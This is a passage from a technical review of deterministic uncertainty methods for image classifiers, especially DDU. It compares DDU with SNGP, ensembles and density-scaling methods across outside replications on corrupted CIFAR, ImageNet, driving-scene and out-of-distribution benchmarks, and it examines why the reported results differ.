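SNGP did about as well as the ensemble on MNIST and SVHN and somewhat better on the other two datasets. DDU had the lowest score in the table on every dataset except Fashion-MNIST, where it beat both softmax entropy and the ensemble. The gap between DDU and softmax entropy on CIFAR-10 could be chance, because the results varied a lot between training runs (±0.109 for DDU and ±0.174 for softmax entropy). The gap on SVHN is much less likely to be chance, because the results varied less (±0.073 for DDU and ±0.005 for softmax entropy).

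The two rotation tests are weak evidence about DDU. The method relies on residual connections to keep different inputs apart, and a plain fully connected network has none. Postels and colleagues list residual layers as a requirement of both DDU and SNGP. Large rotations can also change the correct label, since a 6 rotated 180 degrees becomes a 9. The noise tests avoid both problems but cover only one kind of corruption.

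This version also includes AUROC curves, but they measure shift detection, which is the task of telling perturbed test images from unperturbed ones. Most of the single-network methods behaved much like dropout and the ensemble as the perturbation grew. DDU was the exception, even though its developers had reported good results on this task.

### Corrupted CIFAR images

In the 2022 version, Postels and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, with 15 types of corruption at five severities. Here the AUROC measures error ranking. These are the CIFAR-10-C results with all severities pooled:

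| Method | AUROC | rAULC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.441 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 |

The ensemble performs best even with mutual information, which is often its weaker uncertainty score. SNGP closes three quarters of the AUROC gap between softmax entropy and the ensemble, but less than half of the rAULC gap. Since the rAULC gives more weight to confident mistakes, SNGP probably makes more errors than the ensemble among its most confident predictions.

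Pooling the severities should have helped DDU. Suppose a test set has 100 clean images, of which the classifier gets 10 wrong, and 100 badly blurred ones, of which it gets 50 wrong. A blur meter gives every blurred image the same high score and every clean image the same low score. Within either group it can't distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. On the pooled images its AUROC is 0.74, because most of the errors are on blurred images and most of the correct predictions are on clean ones. Pooling helps any score that rises with severity in the same way. DDU's developers had reported that density tracks severity well, yet DDU's AUROC here was more than ten points below that of softmax entropy.

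Postels and colleagues also plotted accuracy, AUROC and rAULC against severity for each type of corruption. Comparing methods at a single severity removes the boost that scores get from pooling severities. Accuracy fell similarly for every method. The single-network methods were worse than the baselines at ranking errors across severities, and the density methods were the worst of them. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100-C.

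Training included random changes in brightness and contrast, which are two of the 15 corruptions. Mild versions of those two were therefore not really new to any of the networks, which makes the benchmark slightly easier for all the methods.

### Driving scenes

Blur and noise are easy to add with software, but a car's camera is more likely to encounter dusk and rain. Postels and colleagues therefore extended the test to semantic segmentation of street scenes, with classes such as road, building and sky. The first of their two datasets, Cityscapes-C, applies the same 15 corruptions, again at five severities, to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken from a car, mostly in German cities.

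The second dataset, CARLA-C, comes from the driving simulator CARLA. The training scenes cover four simulated towns, with 32 sequences of 500 frames in each and the sun directly overhead. In the test scenes, the sun drops from 90 degrees above the horizon to 15 in steps of 5 degrees, then to 5 degrees below the horizon in steps of 1 degree. The later steps are smaller because the appearance of a scene changes fastest around sunset. In a separate series, the rain increases step by step, along with cloud, ground wetness and reflections. Every test sequence follows the same route past the same objects, so any difference in the results comes from the light or the weather. Real photographs don't allow this much control, although the simulated scenes are not real streets.

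| Method | CARLA-C, AUROC | CARLA-C, rAULC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| SNGP | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.467 | −0.038 |

DDU's density was no better than a random ordering at identifying errors. Its AUROC was below 0.5, which means that wrong predictions tended to have slightly higher density than correct ones. Postels and colleagues single out CARLA-C as the dataset where DDU's ranking dropped sharply, although density methods also trailed on Cityscapes-C. Segmentation quality fell at a similar rate for all the methods, so an unusually poor classifier does not explain DDU's result.

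On CARLA-C, SNGP at best ties with softmax entropy. Postels and colleagues nevertheless write that SNGP consistently does better than softmax. That claim fits the 2021 version of their paper much better. That version tested neither DDU nor ensembles on segmentation, and its rAULC under a sinking sun was 0.259 for softmax entropy, 0.667 for SNGP, 0.725 for MIR and 0.912 for Monte Carlo dropout. Between the two versions, softmax entropy went from by far the worst of those four methods to level with SNGP.

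A change in what they ranked may explain this. In 2021 they averaged the uncertainty over each image and ranked whole images by the share of pixels the network had labeled correctly. In 2022 they may have ranked single pixels instead, since an error-ranking AUROC requires each prediction to be either right or wrong, which suits pixels but not whole images, and the appendix derives pixel-level uncertainties for the shift experiments. Softmax entropy is high along the edges of objects, where segmentation errors are common even in good light, so it could rank pixels well but barely detect that an entire image has become harder. If so, the two versions measure different things, and SNGP's earlier lead still matters for detecting when a camera's output as a whole has become unreliable.

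The example pictures show how softmax entropy can miss such a change. With the sun 5 degrees below the horizon, every network shown labels almost the whole sky as "building". The softmax network is the most confident in this mistake and is uncertain mainly near object borders. SNGP, MIR and dropout assign higher uncertainty to the mislabeled regions.

### Detecting foreign datasets

Postels and colleagues also tested how well each method detects images from other datasets. These results give the best clue to how closely their version of DDU follows the original. Their 2022 table adds DCU, which uses contrastive training to teach a network to treat altered copies of one image as similar and different images as dissimilar. The figures are AUROC, averaged over five training runs.

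| Training set and foreign set | Dropout | Ensemble | SNGP | MIR | DCU | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.885 | 0.937 | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.992 | 0.663 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.820 | 0.758 | 0.861 | 0.840 | 0.921 | 0.638 |
| CIFAR-10, STL-10 | 0.686 | 0.875 | 0.726 | 0.752 | 0.725 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.846 | 0.741 | 0.795 | 0.809 | 0.978 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.735 | 0.756 | 0.686 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.764 |
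| CIFAR-100, STL-10 | 0.772 | 0.801 | 0.744 | 0.789 | 0.798 | 0.698 |

When trained on CIFAR-10, DDU is the worst method on both SVHN and CIFAR-100. When trained on CIFAR-100, it is competitive and has the highest score on CIFAR-10, although its lead over the ensemble and DCU is well within the variation between runs.

DDU's three scores with CIFAR-10 as the training set are all poor, the highest being 0.737. Its 0.663 on SVHN is low enough to suggest a misplaced column, but rearranging the scores would not produce a good result. The 2021 version also gives a similar figure for SVHN, 0.690.

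The ensemble's figures are more suspect. Its AUROC was 0.798 on SVHN and 0.982 on STL-10 in the 2021 version, and 0.937 and 0.875 in the 2022 version. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so it should be hard to separate, and no other method in either version gets above 0.77 on it. When trained on CIFAR-10, the 2022 ensemble also scores ten points lower on CIFAR-100 than a single SNGP network. These numbers are a poor basis for claims for or against ensembles, including the claim by Postels and colleagues that single-network methods can outperform them at this task.

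### How faithful the DDU replication is

An early version of the DDU paper, *Deterministic Neural Networks with Appropriate Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), reports results for a ResNet-50, the architecture named in the main text of the outside test. These results allow a closer comparison than the Wide ResNet results do. The table compares AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the ensembles scored by mutual information in both cases.

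| Method | SVHN, outside test | SVHN, DDU's developers | CIFAR-100, outside test | CIFAR-100, DDU's developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.861 | 0.893 |
| Ensemble | 0.937 | 0.941 | 0.758 | 0.898 |
| DDU | 0.663 | 0.948 | 0.638 | 0.900 |

The two groups report nearly the same results for SNGP, but their DDU results differ by 28 points on one foreign set and 26 on the other, far more than the variation between training runs. Either the developers' result depends on details that the outside team did not reproduce, or the outside team made a mistake.

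Postels and colleagues reimplemented every method in one software library, using public code where they could find it. They list public code for SNGP, DUQ and DUE but not for DDU, so they presumably implemented DDU from its description. That could explain why SNGP's results carried over so much better than DDU's.

The networks were also weaker. They reached about 88 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 96 percent for the Wide ResNet in the DDU paper and 94.9 percent for its ResNet-50. The lower accuracy suggests that their features separate the classes less cleanly, so a Gaussian for each class would describe the data less well. One likely cause of the lower accuracy is that Postels and colleagues did not use random crops, a standard way of varying CIFAR images during training. The size of the network is also uncertain, because their training details name a ResNet-18 while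 the main text names a ResNet-50. Still, weak networks can't be the whole explanation, because SNGP used similar ones.

Other differences affect DDU in particular:

- Mukhoti and colleagues make two changes to the standard ResNet so that fewer differences between inputs get lost. Where a shortcut connection shrinks the image, they average each patch of four pixels, while the usual design reads only the top-left one. They also use an activation function that lets weak negative signals through. The training details for the outside test mention neither change.
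- Postels and colleagues reduced the features to 100 numbers and fitted the Gaussians on 64 batches of data. At their batch size of 128, that is 8,192 images, about a sixth of the training set. Each class then has roughly 820 images from which to estimate a covariance matrix with 5,050 distinct entries. This is feasible, but noisier than using the whole training set, as the developers do.
- They chose settings, including the cap for spectral normalization, by the loss on validation data. This favors good classification and not necessarily informative densities. However, they found only a weak link between the strength of this regularization and ranking quality, so a different cap would probably not have changed much.

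Postels and colleagues say they also changed the score, using only the Gaussian under which the input is most likely instead of DDU's weighted sum over all the class Gaussians. This change can hardly matter. With ten equally common classes, the weighted sum is between a tenth of the highest single density and the whole of it, so the two log scores differ by at most log 10, or 2.3. When one Gaussian dominates, as it does for most images, the difference is constant and the order of the images does not change. Even if features with 100 entries were perfectly Gaussian, the log density of ordinary images would vary with a standard deviation of about 7, and foreign images should lie much further out, so a shift of at most 2.3 cannot lower an AUROC from 0.95 to 0.66.

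Elsewhere, the appendix describes the score as the density under the Gaussian for the network's predicted class. That version could differ more, but mainly where the softmax layer and the Gaussians give different classes. In those cases the prediction is more likely to be wrong and the input's density under the predicted class would be low, so the change should help DDU rank errors.

DCU's results also suggest that DDU's problem is more likely to come from its features, or from how Postels and colleagues fitted the Gaussians to them, than from the score. DCU fits one Gaussian per class and uses the most likely one, just as this version of DDU does, and it reached 0.992 on SVHN, so this score evidently works well when the features are good.

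Competing interests are a further reason for care. Janis Postels, Luc Van Gool and Federico Tombari co-wrote both the outside test and the 2020 paper behind MIR, a density method that competes directly with DDU. In the DDU paper, Mukhoti and colleagues had criticized the 2020 method for leaving its features unconstrained and cited its AUROC of 0.74 on SVHN as far behind newer approaches. In the outside test, MIR gets 0.916 on the same task and DDU gets 0.663. But there is little sign that the evaluators favored their own method. Their summary marks both MIR and DDU as poorly calibrated and gives a passing mark only to SNGP, which none of them developed.

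Because of these doubts, the exact CIFAR-10-C figures should be given little weight. An implementation that struggles to tell house numbers from animals and vehicles would probably rank errors badly too, even if the method itself were sound. The CIFAR-100 experiments are more informative. In them, DDU's AUROC on SVHN was 0.809, not far from the 0.873 that Mukhoti and colleagues report for their ResNet-50, and it detected CIFAR-10 images as well as any other method did. Yet the density methods still ranked errors on CIFAR-100-C worse than the baselines did. So a density score that detects images from other datasets reasonably well can still rank errors on corrupted images poorly. Postels and colleagues attribute this to the fixed weights of single-network methods, which leave out uncertainty about the weights.

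### Density without the softmax entropy

Even if the replication were perfect, DDU's developers could object that the test evaluates only half of their method. DDU uses softmax entropy to identify ambiguous images, such as the smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7. If the training set contains many such digits, their density is high, but a classifier that has to guess will get about half of them wrong. Postels and colleagues ranked all predictions by density alone, so each of these mistakes counted against DDU.

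To test the full method, an evaluator would first apply the developers' density threshold. They could then use softmax entropy to rank the inputs that pass, and rank all the rejected ones as more uncertain. On clean and mildly corrupted images, where most inputs should pass, the method would probably perform about as well as softmax entropy alone, which scored 0.782 on CIFAR-10-C against 0.673 for density.

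The objection is weaker for severe corruption. If density works as intended, most badly corrupted images fall below the threshold, where the developers advise against trusting the softmax entropy. The full method can then only reject all these images, including the ones the classifier gets right, or rank them by density, as Postels and colleagues did.

DDU's developers, Mukhoti and colleagues, also used density alone to identify likely errors in the Pascal VOC experiment, where it beat softmax entropy, dropout and an ensemble. They fitted one Gaussian per class and treated every pixel as a separate data point, after checking that pixels of the same class have similar features wherever they are in the image. So density can rank segmentation errors when it is implemented well and the photographs resemble the training data. On CARLA-C, where the light and weather change, it ranked errors no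 better than chance, but the implementation was also different. To separate the effect of the new conditions from that of the implementation, someone would have to run the developers' own segmentation model on the CARLA-C scenes.

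## 2024: Nineteen methods on corrupted ImageNet images

Postels and colleagues left it unclear whether DDU or their version of it was at fault, and they tested it only on small images and street scenes. Mucsányi and colleagues ran the first large-scale check, presented at NeurIPS in 2024. They tested 19 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet, leaving out DUQ because of memory and stability problems. On ImageNet, DDU was the worst of the 18 at telling moderately corrupted images from clean ones.

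On ImageNet, all the methods started from the same pretrained ResNet-50, and each trained for 50 more passes through the data. Tuning the methods and running the best settings with five random seeds took 1.5 years of GPU time. The baseline, an ordinary softmax network, was 78.5 percent accurate, so weak classifiers are a less likely explanation for poor results here than in the earlier test.

The choice of score affects all the comparisons. For methods that produce several predictions per image, such as ensembles and SNGP, Mucsányi and colleagues computed up to 14 uncertainty scores and reported the best one for each task. For DDU, they used feature density to detect shift and scores based on the softmax output for everything else. DDU's results on error ranking, abstention and calibration therefore reflect the softmax output of a spectrally normalized network, not feature density.

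### Detecting corrupted images

In the main detection test, half the images were clean and half came from ImageNet-C at severity 2, across all corruption types. Mucsányi and colleagues report that this severity lowers accuracy by 27%. The classifier therefore still gets about 57 percent of the corrupted images right if the drop is relative, or 51 percent if it is in percentage points.

DDU had an AUROC of only 0.675, although its developers had reported that it detected corrupted CIFAR-10 images well. Mucsányi and colleagues present most of their other results as bar charts sorted from best to worst, so the table shows each method's rank among the 18.

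| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SNGP | 11 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Softmax baseline | 16 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| DDU | 10 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Mahalanobis | 1 | 1 | 3 | 17 | 17 |

DDU did better than SNGP and the baseline on the mildest corruptions but worse than every other method on the rest. Every method's AUROC rose with severity, so density did respond to stronger corruption, but DDU's AUROC rose more slowly than that of the other methods.

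One possible cause is that a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so the covariance matrix for each class has about 2.1 million distinct entries, while ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class. With so few images, as with CIFAR-100, the density depends on the correction the implementer adds to the matrix. This can't be the whole explanation, because DDU's developers faced the same problem on ImageNet and still got an AUROC of 71 percent on ImageNet-O. However, ImageNet-O contains unfamiliar objects, and a rough density estimate may be good enough to detect those but not slightly blurred versions of familiar ones.

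The choice of scores may also explain part of DDU's distance from the leaders. The runner-up at severity 2 was a shallow ensemble, a single network with several output layers. When Mucsányi and colleagues scored it by mutual information, the measure recommended in theory for this task, it dropped to the level of the baseline. DDU had only the one score its developers recommend. This doesn't explain why DDU lost to the baseline, which is a single network with few scores to choose from.

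### Tuning on the shift being tested

The Mahalanobis method is closely related to DDU, yet it came first in the same test. It also fits Gaussians to features, but it does so in several layers of the network, and it slightly alters each image before scoring it to make familiar and unfamiliar inputs easier to tell apart. A logistic regression then combines the scores from the layers. Mahalanobis was the only method with a component trained on corrupted images. Mucsányi and colleagues trained the regression on held-out clean and corrupted images, with the corruption at the same severity as in the main test.

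Both kinds of ensemble overtook it at severity 3, and it did worse than the baseline at severities 4 and 5. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that a detector trained at severity 2 does not generalize well to stronger corruption. For example, the regression may have put most of its weight on layers that react to faint noise, which are not necessarily the best layers for recognizing a badly distorted image.

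The first place at severity 2 therefore shows how well a detector can recognize a shift when its developers already have examples of it. That is useful to a factory that knows its camera lens will get dusty. But it is little evidence of how the detector would handle problems nobody anticipated, which are the main reason most users want an uncertainty estimate. Even the test at severity 3 was fairly easy, because only the strength of the corruptions was new. A stricter test would tune the detector on some types of corruption, such as noise and blur, and test it on others, such as fog.

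Tuning on corrupted images explains why Mahalanobis came first, but the lack of it doesn't explain why DDU came last. Sixteen other methods also had no corrupted images to learn from, and all of them beat DDU at severity 2.

### Ranking errors

Mahalanobis was the best method at detecting mild corruption, but it was the worst of the 18 methods at ranking wrong predictions as more uncertain than correct ones. This was true on clean ImageNet images and on corrupted ones at every severity.

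Most of the other methods performed similarly. On clean ImageNet images, most had an error-ranking AUROC within 0.014 of the baseline's, so the ranks below can make small differences look large. The ranks are out of 18 for ImageNet and 19 for CIFAR-10, and the columns for severities 1 to 5 cover only corrupted images.

| Dataset and method | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
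| ImageNet, deep ensemble | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| ImageNet, SNGP | 8 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| ImageNet, softmax baseline | 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| ImageNet, DDU | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, SNGP | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, softmax baseline | 8 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, DDU | 16 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

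The CIFAR-10 results agree with those of Postels and colleagues, who also found that ensembles and SNGP rank errors better than softmax does. But on ImageNet, the softmax baseline ranks errors better than the ensemble from severity 2 upwards, and better than SNGP at severities 1 to 4.

The ensemble came third at every severity when the test set mixed clean and corrupted images. Mixing them favors any uncertainty score that rises under corruption, so these results don't show the ensemble's decline on corrupted images alone.

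The ImageNet ensemble may also be weaker than a standard one. The networks in an ensemble usually start from different random weights, but Mucsányi and colleagues started all five ImageNet networks from the same pretrained weights, so only further training could make them differ. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks from scratch, which may be one reason the ensemble did so much better on that dataset.

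Two methods clearly beat the baseline at ranking errors on ImageNet, and one of them, the Posterior Network (PostNet), uses feature density. It learns a flexible density for each class together with the classifier and turns these densities into the predicted probabilities, so an image with low density under every class gets nearly equal probabilities for all classes. PostNet ranked second on clean ImageNet images and at all five corruption severities. However, it was less accurate than the baseline, and its advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues compared methods at similar accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it ranked between 10th and 16th. These results are weak evidence that density can help rank errors on ImageNet, and PostNet uses density quite differently from DDU.

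### Abstaining from uncertain predictions

A user who can send doubtful images to a human cares about the accuracy of the predictions that remain. To measure this, Mucsányi and colleagues removed the most uncertain predictions in steps, computed the accuracy of the rest at each step, and took the area under the resulting curve. Unlike AUROC, this area also increases when the classifier makes fewer mistakes overall.

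Every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.91 on clean ImageNet images. The ensemble came first, the baseline sixth, SNGP tenth and DDU fifteenth. Most of the methods were within 0.03 of one another, and even the ensemble had only a small advantage over a single softmax network. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the scores were above 0.99 and differed little between methods.

On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25 percent at severity 5, but the error-ranking AUROC stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell along with accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of ImageNet's training images may explain the difference. If so, results on the small datasets used in most of this literature overstate how much harder it becomes to rank errors under shift and how much a special uncertainty method can help.

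### Calibration

On clean ImageNet images, DDU had the third-lowest expected calibration error. The ensemble came sixth, SNGP 13th and the baseline 14th. DDU's softmax probabilities were temperature-scaled, a step that alone raised the baseline from 14th place to seventh.

Mucsányi and colleagues plot calibration error under shift for only four methods and only at severity 1. The baseline is the only method from the tables above that appears in that plot. Its calibration held up on ImageNet but got much worse on CIFAR-10. For every method and severity, they also report the average log of the probability that the method gave to its prediction being right when it was right, or wrong when it was wrong. This measure rewards both good ranking and good calibration. The table shows the range of ranks across clean images and all five severities.

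| Method | ImageNet, of 18 | CIFAR-10, of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 4–6 | 1–2 |
| DDU | 3–9 | 3–8 |
| Softmax baseline | 13–16 | 9–12 |
| SNGP | 12–16 | 13–15 |

SNGP's poor results are surprising, because its developers had reported much better calibration than a single network's on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. An experiment in which Mucsányi and colleagues trained on different shares of CIFAR-10 may help explain them. On ordinary test images, SNGP's average mutual information was 0.016 with a tenth of the training data, 0.001 with half and 0.000 with all of it, while the ensemble's was 0.161, 0.062 and 0.037. With the full training set, the variance of SNGP's last layer therefore had almost no effect on its predictions for these images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had warned that this layer's uncertainty shrinks too much as the dataset grows, even in regions with no data. The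 result fits that warning but does not confirm it, because uncertainty about ordinary test images should shrink as training data are added.

### Validation data and pretrained weights

Mucsányi and colleagues list DDU among four methods that need a validation set to train their uncertainty estimates. According to their appendix, however, they fitted DDU's Gaussians to training features and used the validation set only to choose the temperature for the softmax output. Mukhoti and colleagues, who developed DDU, also applied temperature scaling and fitted the Gaussians to the training set once the network was trained. The validation set could affect DDU's calibration and, very slightly, its error ranking, but not its density or its last place in shift detection.

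The pretrained weights are a more serious concern. DDU's developers apply spectral normalization from the start of training, but for ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues added it to a network that had already been trained without it. If that network's features had collapsed, 50 more passes through the training data may not have restored the lost distances between inputs. This could have made both DDU and SNGP worse at detecting shift on ImageNet.

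SNGP still did reasonably well, so late normalization does not by itself ruin a method. It even seems to have helped SNGP, whose Gaussian-process layer without spectral normalization detected corruption on ImageNet worse than full SNGP at every severity. At severity 1, the version without spectral normalization ranked 18th and full SNGP ranked 11th. However, DDU depends more directly on distances between features, and Mucsányi and colleagues did not test its density without spectral normalization.

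The search for good settings is another source of doubt. It selected the settings that gave the best ranking of errors on validation data, and for DDU that ranking was based on the softmax output. A learning rate that suits the softmax output may not produce features that suit a Gaussian density.

The CIFAR-10 repeat removes the problem of pretrained weights, because its Wide ResNet-28-10 networks started from scratch. These are the shift-detection ranks among the 19 methods:

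| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SNGP | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Softmax baseline | 14 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| DDU | 8 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

DDU ranks in the middle here and beats the baseline at every severity except 3. It does much better than on ImageNet, but the result falls short of the original claim that DDU detects corrupted CIFAR-10 images better than other single-network methods, because SNGP beats it at all five severities. Mahalanobis leads at every severity, so a detector tuned at one severity does not always fail at the next.

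The two datasets differ in too many ways for the repeat to show how much of DDU's decline on ImageNet comes from the pretrained weights. The other methods also changed rank. The correlation between the shift-detection rankings on the two datasets was only 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Good results on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence that DDU or any of the other methods will do well on ImageNet.

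### How training and architecture affect density methods

In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann varied the components of such methods one at a time. They tested DUE and the Natural Posterior Network (NatPN), a successor to PostNet that also learns a density over features. Charpentier and Günnemann helped develop NatPN, so only the DUE results are independent. The study did not include DDU, but several of the findings are relevant to how DDU works.

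With CIFAR-100 as the training set, Charpentier and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one first trained as an ordinary classifier on the same images, averaging their scores for detecting images from five other datasets. Ordinary pretraining lowered NatPN's density-based score from 85.8 to 76.9, while the score based on its overall predictive uncertainty hardly changed, from 79.9 to 79.0. For DUE, pretraining made little difference (80.0 without it and 81.7 with it). This supports the suspicion that Mucsányi and colleagues put density at a disadvantage by starting from a finished ImageNet classifier. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet dataset gave the best results, 89.1 for NatPN and 90.2 for DUE, so the harm depends on the kind of pretraining.

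Charpentier and colleagues found that training the uncertainty layer together with the network did better on most measures than training it on top of frozen features, which is the closest equivalent of DDU's procedure. They also found that using more features improved accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data, but too many made training numerically unstable and could worsen detection. DDU's Gaussians require no training, so DDU may avoid this instability, but it still faces the difficulty of estimating a density in many dimensions.

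Larger and newer networks helped, but the gains in detection shrank. For NatPN, moving from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50 raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 80.3 to 84.2 percent and the density-based detection score from 81.8 to 89.1. Moving to a Swin transformer, a more recent architecture, raised accuracy to 88.0 percent but the detection score only to 90.2.

The result least favorable to DDU's design concerns its combination of residual connections and limited stretching. Charpentier and colleagues confirmed that this combination reduces feature collapse, and attributed most of the reduction to the residual connections. The combination improved detection on simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of medical images of tissue. It also lowered accuracy on shifted data. They argue that a network forced to keep information it does not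 need for its task can be misled by that information. For instance, a network that learns to read gray digits does not need color, but if its features must register color, they change when the digits are colored, and the network makes more mistakes. The sensitivity that helps density detect a shift can therefore make the classifier less robust to it.

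## 2023 to 2025: Using density to adjust predicted probabilities

DDU keeps density separate from the softmax output, and in the test by Postels and colleagues, density alone ranked errors worse than softmax entropy did. Two methods presented at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Density-Softmax and Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning (DAEDL), combine the two signals by lowering the confidence of a prediction when density is low. Probabilistic skip connections, from 2025, instead address DDU's need for a network trained with spectral normalization.

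### Scaling the logits

Density-Softmax and DAEDL both turn an input's feature density into a factor s between 0 and 1, multiply every logit by it, and then apply softmax:

p(y|x) = exp(s × logit of y) / Σ exp(s × logit of k), summed over the classes k.

With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the factor has this effect:

| Density factor s | Scaled logits | Probability of the leading class |
|---|---|---|
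| 1 | 4 and 0 | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 1 and 0 | 73.1% |
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 50% |

Multiplying the logits by s is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/s, so this is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input. A positive factor never changes which class has the highest logit, so it can't correct a wrong predicted class. It can change which of two images gets the more confident prediction, which can make error ranking better or worse.

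Bui and Liu (2023), in *Density-Softmax*, train their model in three steps:

1. They train an ordinary classifier with a gradient penalty, an extra loss term that pushes the largest factor by which the features stretch a small change in the input towards 1. It replaces spectral normalization.
2. They freeze the features and fit a normalizing flow to them. A flow is a network that reversibly transforms the features into a simple distribution, which makes their density easy to compute. They then rescale the density to lie between 0 and 1.
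3. They retrain the last layer with the density factor in place. If ordinary training images have a factor of 0.5, for instance, the layer can learn logits of 8 where it would otherwise have learned 4.

DAEDL, which Yoon and Kim (2024) introduced in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, stays closer to DDU. It uses spectral normalization and one Gaussian per class, and it applies the factor only after training:

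s = (log q(z) − d_min) / (d_max − d_min), cut off at 0 and 1.

Here q(z) is the feature density, and d_min and d_max are the lowest and highest log densities among the training images. The network is "evidential", meaning it outputs a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Each class has a parameter α = exp(s × logit), which works like a count of the evidence for that class. Dividing each α by their sum gives the probabilities in the table above, and the sum is a second uncertainty score. For logits of 4 and 0, the sum falls from 55.6 at s = 1 to 3.7 at s = 0.25 and 2 at s = 0.

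### How the correction can go wrong

The factor s depends on how unusual an image is, not on whether the classifier gets it wrong. Suppose brightening 100 photographs moves their features into a region where s is 0.25, but the classifier still labels 95 of them correctly. With logits of 4 and 0, plain softmax is 98.2 percent confident, which is 3.2 points too high. Scaling lowers the confidence to 73.1 percent, which is 21.9 points too low. If a blur lowered the density by the same amount but also reduced accuracy to 73 percent, the scaled confidence would almost match the accuracy.

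Bui and Liu state a proposition that density scaling can reduce calibration error when softmax is overconfident at every confidence level. Softmax is overconfident on the brightened photographs, but density scaling makes the calibration error there about seven times larger. To reduce the error, the correction must also be about the right size, which the formula does not ensure.

DAEDL's factor is also sensitive to single training images. If the log densities of the training images run from −200 to 0, a corrupted image that scores −250 gets a factor of 0, so every class gets the same probability. If the training set also included one very odd photograph with a log density of −1,000, the corrupted image's factor would be 0.75, and with logits of 4 and 0 its confidence would rise from 50 to 95.3 percent. The cutoff at zero is also a problem under strong corruption, because all images less typical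 than the least typical training image get equal confidence. Confidence then can't separate errors from correct predictions among them.

### Density-Softmax on corrupted images

Bui and Liu compared their method with DDU, SNGP and a four-member ensemble. These are their results for a Wide ResNet-28-10, with scores on corrupted images averaged over all corruption types and severities. The last column is the AUPR for the near-OOD test, with CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set.

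| Method | CIFAR-10-C, accuracy | CIFAR-10-C, ECE | CIFAR-100-C, accuracy | CIFAR-100-C, ECE | Near-OOD, AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.1 | 0.153 | 51.4 | 0.239 | 0.745 |
| DDU | 76.0 | 0.153 | 51.3 | 0.240 | 0.797 |
| SNGP | 78.5 | 0.078 | 54.6 | 0.092 | 0.801 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9 | 0.087 | 54.1 | 0.138 | 0.780 |
| Density-Softmax | 79.2 | 0.060 | 54.7 | 0.089 | 0.804 |

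Density-Softmax has the best figure in every column, but its lead over SNGP is small except in calibration on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, where Bui and Liu did not test DDU, the calibration errors were 0.042 for Density-Softmax, 0.045 for SNGP and 0.047 for the ensemble. The ensemble was slightly more accurate there, at 44.9 percent against 44.6. On the far-OOD test with SVHN, SNGP had the highest AUPR at 0.923, compared with 0.910 for Density-Softmax and 0.890 for DDU.

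DDU's calibration figures describe only its softmax output, and Bui and Liu left out the temperature scaling that DDU's developers use. The comparison with SNGP is more informative because SNGP, like Bui and Liu's method, adjusts the predicted probabilities.

The gains in accuracy must come from the changes in training, because the density factor doesn't change the order of the classes. The gradient penalty probably accounts for most of the gains. Without it, accuracy on images with the strongest defocus blur fell from 91.2 to 78.6 percent. Removing the density factor raised the calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 0.01 to 0.03.

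The averages can also hide the problem with harmless changes. A single network is so overconfident on CIFAR-10-C as a whole that almost any cut in confidence improves its average calibration, even if the cut is too large for mild corruptions. The result on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to resemble the CIFAR-10 test set, is more encouraging. Accuracy falls only moderately on these photographs, and Density-Softmax still had a calibration error of 0.016, compared with 0.025 for the ensemble and 0.064 for both SNGP and the single network. Bui and Liu's main results do not include error ranking, so they don't show whether the adjusted confidence is any better than density alone for finding mistakes.

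### An outside test on text

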